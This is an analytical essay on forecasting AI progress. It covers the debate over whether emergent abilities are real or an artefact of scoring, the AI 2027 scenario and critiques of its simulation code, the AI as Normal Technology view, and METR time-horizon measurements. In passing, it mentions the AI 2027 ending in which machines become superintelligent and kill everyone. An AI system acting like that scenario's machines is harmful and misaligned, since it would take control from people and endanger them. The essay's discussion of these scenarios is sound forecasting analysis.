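| Medal | Silver in 2024, gold in 2025 | Sudden |
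| Time allowed | Up to three days for a problem in 2024, the students' limits in 2025 | Sudden |
| World output | No visible change | No takeoff at all |
| Expectations | Christiano had given gold 8%, and prediction markets thought it unlikely in 2025 | Sudden |

The medals make the improvement look more abrupt than the points do. In 2024 the gold medal began at 29 points, and Google's system missed it by one point. The scoring of other tests can also create or hide a jump, as it did when a slowly improving chess program began to win its matches.

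Inputs usually look smoother than any of these. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown several times over each year for more than a decade, so anyone looking only at spending and chips will see steady growth. Progress on tests may look steady too. Alexander Wei of OpenAI listed four mathematics tests that language models had mastered in turn, which take the best human solvers about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem. Because each time is ten times the last, progress looks steady on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale nearly all of it comes in the final step.

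Surprise is the least reliable of the measures, because it depends on the forecaster as well as the machine. People can be surprised by steady progress they failed to predict, or unsurprised by a sudden jump they expected. In 2021 Wei's academic supervisor had him predict how well AI would do by July 2025 on MATH, the second of those four tests. He guessed 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic, but that month he announced the gold medal.

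Christiano chose output as his measure because it captures what matters to most people, but it responds late to progress. Companies need time to adopt a new system, and a new drug still has to go through trials. In the November 2026 interview, Patel asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Someone who relied on revenue would conclude that AI was losing momentum, even though measurements of research suggested it was gaining momentum.

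*Thomas Larsen's shortform* calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff bad concepts because people define them in so many ways. Christiano's test specifies what would have to happen, but not how to measure output. According to a reply that is evidently his, the same takeoff could be fast on some measures and slow on others, depending on how much AI research is worth compared with other kinds of thinking. If a company's machines do the work of a million researchers and the company sells none of that work, official statistics will record very little, but valuing it at researchers' salaries could show that output had been rising steeply for years.

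## Emergent abilities: real jumps or an effect of scoring

The Olympiad medals made progress in mathematics look more abrupt than the points did. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether scoring has the same effect when they test language models of different sizes. If larger models really gain abilities without warning, tests of today's models reveal little about what the next ones will do, and some of the new abilities could be dangerous.

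### The claim of 2022

Language models get better at predicting text as developers add computing power. Developers measure this with the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have followed over a more than ten-millionfold range of computing power.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected abilities that did not seem to improve smoothly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On the tasks they chose, small models did no better than guessing, while models beyond a certain size scored well above that.

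One task tested three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose sharply at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

The other was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance without a major change to that design, which showed that the obstacle had been size. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

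These sizes can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. There was also no PaLM model between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so nobody could tell whether the score on Word in Context jumped or rose steadily between those sizes.

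Wei and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their claim, which is that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady improvement. On six tasks, they found that loss fell with model size even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

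### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a theory. It rests on the calculation that explained the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi: if each of L symbols is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. Here, though, p rises as models grow. For an answer of 50 symbols:

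| Chance that each symbol is right | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes but hardly changes the final column. A further rise to 99% increases that column by more than 50 points. Someone who sees only the final column will think the model suddenly learned the task.

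A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each symbol right 90% of the time should get about one answer in 200 completely right, so on a 100-question test it will score zero about 60% of the time and appear to have no ability at all.

Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes often cluster because one leads to another. If the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer answers, more answers have none, so the true success rate would be higher than the table shows.

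The theory fits the arithmetic results fairly well. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give scores for three-digit addition from models of three sizes. Taking the cube root of each score gives a rough accuracy per digit, if answers have three digits and mistakes are independent:

| Parameters | Sums completely right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
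| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Between the two smaller models, each doubling in size adds about 6 points to the score for complete sums. Between the two larger ones, each doubling adds about 19, so progress seems to accelerate. But the gain in accuracy per digit falls from about 19 points per doubling to 13.

### Three tests of the theory

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3, which outsiders could use. They tested four versions, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. More test questions showed that even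 the smallest model did better than chance. Four sizes are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially as the largest model was 26 times the size of the next. But both curves were based on the same answers, so the difference between them must come from the scoring.

Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods produced a sudden jump. They also analysed a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand and published separately in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities on that list appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model puts the highest probability on the right option, and no marks otherwise.

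The multiple-choice result answers Wei and colleagues' reason for doubting this explanation. If a question has two options and the probability of the right one rises from 49% to 51%, the mark goes from zero to one. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and 100%, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to LaMDA's answers, the jumps disappeared. They could not rescore PaLM's answers because outsiders had no access to the model, so they left its jump on Word in Context unexplained. The 92% figure would also be less impressive if most BIG-Bench tests used those two scoring methods anyway.

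Finally, they created jumps deliberately in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities:

| Network's task | Smooth measure | Score that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise handwritten digits | Share of digits right | Credit only if up to five digits in a row are all right |
| Recognise characters from many alphabets | Share of characters right | Credit only if three in a row are all right |
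| Compress and rebuild small photographs | Average error | Share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff |

This proves that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in language models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) called the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities in the preprint, but softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the published version.

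Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, offer another explanation. The prompts in these tests often include worked examples, and larger models are better at copying the method those examples show. Sudden success at, say, unscrambling words might then reflect a general skill at using examples.

### When only a perfect answer is useful

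Many tasks outside the laboratory are also all-or-nothing. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong place or nowhere, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For an employer with a task like this, only the last column of the table of 50-symbol answers matters. Although the model's skill improves steadily, its usefulness really does jump. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the best measure arguably depends on what people want.

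This weakens one step in Christiano's case for gradual progress, his claim that a slightly worse machine will be almost as useful. A model with 95% accuracy per symbol might be hardly worth using for a task that a model with 99% accuracy per symbol completes most of the time.

When answers can be checked, the jump in success remains, but it can appear in a weaker model. Suppose a model makes thirty independent attempts and a computer can test each answer with little computation, as it can with many programs. At 95% accuracy per symbol, the chance that at least one attempt is perfect is about 91%, against 8% for a single attempt. At 90% accuracy per symbol, the chance with thirty attempts is only about 14%.

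Usefulness across an economy is likely to rise more smoothly than usefulness on any one task, because tasks differ in length. A model that gets each symbol right 99% of the time gets a 10-symbol answer right 90% of the time, a 50-symbol answer 61% of the time and a 200-symbol answer 13% of the time. Short tasks become practical before long ones, so many separate jumps can add up to a gradual change.

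### Abrupt changes during training

Better scoring does not remove every jump. Some appear in the loss itself, which reflects even small improvements. The best-known example involves induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

An attention head is a part of a network that selects which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together. Suppose "Mr Dursley" appears in a text, and "Mr" comes up again. The earlier head has marked each token with the one before it. The later head, called an induction head, finds the token marked "Mr", which is "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The method works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together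 in training.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 networks through training. To measure how well a network used earlier text to predict later text, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved sharply over a short period. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the overall loss curve showed a bump. When the researchers changed the networks' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. Removing the heads from small networks greatly reduced the ability. For large networks, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is only correlational.

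*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an even clearer case in a small network trained on one artificial task. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

These experiments show a single network changing abruptly during training, whereas Wei and colleagues' 2022 claim was about differences between small and large networks. Induction heads formed in networks of every size that Olsson and colleagues studied, provided the network had more than one layer. A developer who compared only the finished models would therefore have seen no sudden difference among them.

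An abrupt change can also be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified network, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the text the network reads, so doubling the length makes the time about four times as long. Nobody has a comparable formula for the abilities of commercial models.

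The most direct evidence that ordinary language models learn this way comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026). The study used Pythia, a family of models whose developers had saved copies throughout training. It compared ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

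The probability a model gave the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose steeply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The rise came at different times in models of the same size, and some of the smaller models never showed it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

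To find the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the rise and imposed them on the copy from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed, so a small internal change made a large difference to what the model could do. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are simple.

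These results are compatible with a smooth overall loss. In another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, a small network had to learn 16 separate rules, and its loss dropped sharply each time it learned one. A commercial model learns far more than 16 things, at different times, so the drops may average out into a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar idea and call it very interesting.

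### Training the same model many times

Companies usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues show how relying on one model per size can mislead. They trained 200 small networks of each size, with different random starting values, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

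At many sizes, most networks either could handle the longer numbers or could not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose this share is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four successive sizes. Someone who trains one network at each size could easily get two failures followed by two successes, and would report a jump between the second and third sizes. Another researcher might find the jump between the first and second.

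The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted digit. This counts against the view that better scoring would smooth out every jump. But the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, which counts against the view that an ability switches on at a particular size. In one set of experiments, no network with fewer than three layers succeeded. This was an abrupt change of another kind, but that minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

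Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. To save computation, they took a finished model with half a billion parameters, erased part of its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero because it did not answer in the right format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all answered properly. A model three times as large reliably answered properly at 10%. The copies shared most of their layers and so were not fully independent, which makes this weaker evidence than the addition experiment. No one has repeated the training of a leading commercial model often enough to see whether its abilities vary in this way.

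### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think both sides of this argument misuse the word "emergence". In physics, a property is emergent if a simpler description of the whole lets us ignore the parts. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows without tracking its molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's ability emergent only if good performance comes with a new, simpler organisation inside the network.

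They list five possible signs of emergence and say that at least some should be present:

- a new organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change to a new organisation
- compressed internal descriptions that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for describing regularities
- abilities from one task that help with others

By this standard, a jump in test scores is poor evidence of emergence. A half-finished program may do nothing until someone adds the last line, and nobody would call the result emergent. The network that learned to track an Othello board is a better candidate, although its scores did not jump with size. Krakauer and colleagues doubt even this case. They point to later work that describes the network's method as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network uses its internal board. The first doubt is reasonable,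 but the second is harder to accept because editing the internal board changed the moves the network predicted.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities but cannot adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. They define intelligence as doing "more with less", which means solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. They say that nobody has shown this in language models, and that the models' size and energy use count against it. This objection is more useful than dismissing the models as mere simulation, because researchers can look for reused ideas inside a network. However, it does not help predict what a model will do, since a system that needs a thousand separate tricks could still do most of the tasks that a mathematician does with ten ideas.

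### Forecasts that the smooth measure improves

A measure that gives partial credit is most useful for forecasting one task within one family of models. If accuracy per symbol has gone from 90% to 95% and is still rising, a developer can expect scores for perfect answers to rise sharply soon, even though they are still near zero. Partial credit also helps in tests for dangerous abilities. Safety testers who record how many steps of an attack on a computer network each attempt completed, rather than only whether it succeeded, can see that a model is getting close to a complete attack before it carries one out.

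*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone claims a jump in ability. These include using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

But a good forecast of the smooth measure can still give a poor forecast of usefulness. In the example with 50 symbols, a developer who predicts 99% accuracy per symbol will expect 61% of answers to be perfect. If the true accuracy is 98%, only 36% will be perfect, about two-fifths fewer than expected.

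The smooth measure also does little to help predict which abilities a single expensive training run will produce, or when. If success depends partly on random starting values, the best forecast is a probability, and estimating it takes many runs. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores will jump or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and other researchers, describes the loss as highly predictable and specific abilities as much less so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed.

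Researchers cannot extrapolate a measure for a task that nobody has thought to test, or assume that the old curve will hold after training methods change. Both limits matter for predictions about AI research, where the task is long, the methods keep changing and it is often unclear what partial credit would mean.

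## AI 2027 and the objection that a forecast is only a model

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast when machines will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published it in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent during 2027, and in one of its two endings the machines kill everyone.

An easy way to dismiss AI 2027 is to call it only a model, or only a war game. This objection uses "simulation" in a different sense from Searle's argument that a simulated mind is not a mind, because it claims that a simulated future tells us nothing about the real one. Dennett's example of a meteorologist shows why the two complaints are separate. The meteorologist's simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, but his forecast can still be right. Whether to trust a forecast depends on its assumptions and how well it fits what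 happens next.

### How the authors built the forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of the *AI 2027* story, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that Alexander rewrote it several times to make it more entertaining, but that the events were the team's best guess at what would happen.

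AI 2027 also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, war games in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out a crisis. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Since the players begin with a superhuman coder, the exercises are not evidence that anyone will build one by 2027. At most, they suggest how companies and governments might behave if someone did.

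The dates came from a computer simulation described in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). The paper defines a superhuman coder as a system that lets a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI agents per research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Together, the agents would have at least 900 times the company's human coding capacity.

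Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends a trend found by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. They then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Their program drew each uncertain number at random from its range, calculated when a superhuman coder would arrive, and repeated this many times.

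The more complicated method starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close further gaps, such as the ability to work with very large programs or without outside feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while those of the professional forecasters the team consulted add up to about 75 months.

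| Middle estimate for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler method | 2027 | 2027 | None given |
| More complicated method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for other factors, such as geopolitics | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

2027 was among the most likely single years, but it was earlier than each forecaster's overall median because each forecast had a long tail of later dates. The story adds uncertainty because every extra event is another chance to be wrong. If ten events must all happen and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance.

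### titotal's critique of the equations

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger with a background in computational physics, published a long critique after reading the simulation's code. He or she mainly criticised the assumption that progress would speed up by itself. Lifland had given a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

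With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time for n doublings on this curve is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), which comes to 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite about 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028, and the starting point hardly matters:

| Start and target | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
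|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years of work | 52 | 235 months | 45 months |

A system that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would have no useful ability, yet this curve puts it less than a year behind one that can manage 15 minutes. A formula with that property might still be a fair approximation over a short period, but it needs independent support. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data and found that they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The 11 data points were too few to choose between them.

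titotal also found that the model matched the past badly, and much of this came from a programming error. The simulation assumes that AI gradually speeds up AI research. In an example that Lifland and Jurkovic give, research runs at 1.1 times its normal pace at the start and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists. They meant the pace to be 1.87 halfway between the two, but the code made it 3.06. The error had moved the middle estimate about nine months too early.

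In the more complicated method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best human in 2026. titotal noticed that the simulation never used this result. It used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

AI Futures Project paid titotal 500 dollars for finding mistakes. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds up the effect of titotal's corrections, those of another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few the group made itself. In the simpler method, Lifland's middle estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

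They kept the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. The horizon can only become infinite with a finite amount of computing and research if at some point it grows faster than exponentially. They also argue that long tasks require much the same skills, so a system that can do a year of work is close to being able to do two years of work.

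The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible and METR compares it with people. If METR requires 80% success on tasks that people often fail, even a superhuman system may have a finite horizon. But the argument concerns where the curve ends, which doesn't settle when the acceleration starts. An acceleration that began only at horizons of several months would have little effect on a forecast for 2027.

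### Correcting a model and dismissing models

When titotal objected to AI 2027's code for research speed, the AI Futures Project could change the code, run it again and report a new date. The complaint that a forecast is only a model identifies nothing to correct, and it applies just as well to a forecast that nothing much will happen. Corrections can also make a forecast more dramatic. The AI Futures Project says that fixing an error in Tom Davidson's takeoff model moved the model's middle estimate for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

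titotal did both kinds of criticism. Most of the critique concerns particular assumptions, but it ends by urging people not to base life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland's reply uses the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The cost comes first and the benefits arrive over decades, so a student who ignores AI is in effect betting that it will not transform the job market soon. He thinks intuition combined with a model is a better guide than intuition alone. The team compares the scenario with war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armies use although nobody expects a real war to follow the script.

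Lifland is right that the student can't avoid making some forecast, but a model can make people overconfident. The AI 2027 website showed a smooth curve of rising time horizons that the simulation had not produced, and Lifland agreed with titotal that the curve did not represent the model. Without it, readers might have had a better sense of how little anyone knew.

### AI as Normal Technology

The main rival to AI 2027 also appeared in April 2025. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They think that capability, application and adoption move at different speeds. The slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* talk illustrate the stages with AI coding:

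| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A language model that can write code | Unsolved research problems |
| Application | A code editor built around the model | Turning a model into a dependable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn new tools |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each user | Organisations, laws and habits must change too |

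A better model speeds up only the first stage directly. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that OpenAI had for nearly a year offered models that reason before answering, but hardly any ChatGPT users chose them. Use rose dramatically only in August 2025, when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Adaptation can take far longer. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone.

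The same article, from September 2025, corrects some misreadings. It explains that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and expresses surprise that disappointment with GPT-5 won its view supporters. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of that view. It also argues that AI systems improving themselves would probably not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie partly outside the technology, but it concedes that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement does happen.

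By their own account, their position is almost tautological, which makes it both plausible and hard to test. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, but they did say they expected the world of 2027 to be much like that of 2025.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. Revenue is one way to check how fast AI is spreading. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate reached 47 billion dollars in May 2026, after growing at an annualised 8,400% over five and a half months. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December.

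Programmers adopted coding assistants quickly once the tools worked well, which counts against any claim that adoption must take decades in every field. But 47 billion dollars is less than 0.05 per cent of world output, and programmers can start using a new tool without waiting for a regulator. Adoption in hospitals and air traffic control would be a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

A commenter in the forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Something like this happened in software in December 2025, when programmers began leaving substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5. It had not happened for work in general by July 2026, when Wiblin described AI managers still struggling to run a café and a shop.

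### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025 both teams signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 team concedes that AI will be broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI automates one part of research, another part will hold up the work, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

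They also agree on many predictions that might seem to separate their views. All of them thought that AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029, so neither outcome would favour one side. At least one shared expectation already looks too cautious. They thought AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but Wiblin's review of 2026 includes an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

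Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved their estimates for strong AGI later after publishing AI 2027. Their middle estimates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor find Kokotajlo's mixed record before AI 2027 telling. They call the technical predictions in his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", eerily accurate, but he accepted that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

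### What a time horizon measures

Both sides discuss METR's measurements more than any other evidence. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, gave GPT-4 (released in March 2023) a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) a horizon of 214 minutes. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

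At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, a curve of METR's type through both points gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + t/16) on tasks that take a person t hours:

| Length of task for a person | Implied success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours cannot be trusted with two days' work. Wiblin gives METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks at its 50% horizon, a model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so they can't raise success much above two-thirds.

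He gives other reasons for caution. METR's tasks are clearly specified, and developers can train models heavily on coding because a computer can check the results. Coding is only part of AI research. The people METR timed had not seen the programs before, and someone who worked on them every day might need only a tenth of the time. Measured against that person, a model's horizon on the same tasks would be up to ten times shorter.

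Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year's work, means multiplying by 125, or roughly seven doublings. From 4 hours it takes about nine. The time this needs depends on which trend continues:

| Doubling time | Period or source | Time to 2,000 hours at 50% success | Time to 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 months | Wiblin's figure for the trend since mid-2024 | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
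| 7 months | METR's trend over 2019–2025 | 4.1 years | 5.2 years |

Counting from early 2026, a model could reach a 50% horizon of one work year by the end of 2027, in mid-2028 or in 2030, and the data can't yet rule out any of these dates. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI 2027 team at AI Futures Project, calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start", which is reasonable if the forecast doesn't rely on the line alone. Wiblin shows why it shouldn't with Anthropic's revenue, which would equal world economic output in early 2028 if it kept growing at its early 2026 rate.

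### Epoch's index and the speed of research

Since METR has run out of long tasks, some forecasters estimate time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from about 40 benchmarks into this single score. Scores on any one benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve because, as Zvi explains, its questions usually don't vary much in difficulty. Models go from solving few of them to solving most of them fairly quickly, which leaves little to measure.

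Wiblin reports that the best score on the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though he says other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. As a rule of thumb, a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the trend that METR measured directly. The agreement is reassuring, but it cannot show that the rule holds for horizons longer than METR can test.

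When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published a chart based on its own version of the index. Wiblin found it the most shocking chart in hundreds of pages of release notes. He describes the pattern as a jump in capabilities that then flattened out. A sharp rise at one company doesn't necessarily break the trend for AI as a whole. If the best models gain 15 points a year and a company 10 points behind catches up within a year, that company gains 25 points while the best score stays on trend.

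The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that the public record shows Anthropic sped up, but that much of this came from catching up with its rivals. The article also reports METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI accounted for just over half of the extra speed, it would by itself have made progress about 1.5 times as fast.

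Anthropic claims only that AI will soon double its pace of progress, not that it already has. Outsiders can't properly check METR's judgement because Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Naam calls this irresponsible. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not establish how much came from AI.

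Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80% of its code, but this could speed up research by much less than the figure suggests. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time on coding and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The same work then takes 64% as long as before, so research goes only about 1.6 times as fast. The rest of the work is the bottleneck, as both teams said in their joint statement. AI 2027's much larger speed-ups depend on machines taking over the other parts of research as well.

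### Naam's workplace figures

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI systems' monthly success rates from January to July on real tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI published an update in November. From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

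Time horizons estimated from the Epoch index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' respective figures. AI 2027 did worse, according to Naam, who says that its original chart had AI completing tasks of several months by late 2026, an overestimate of more than a hundredfold.

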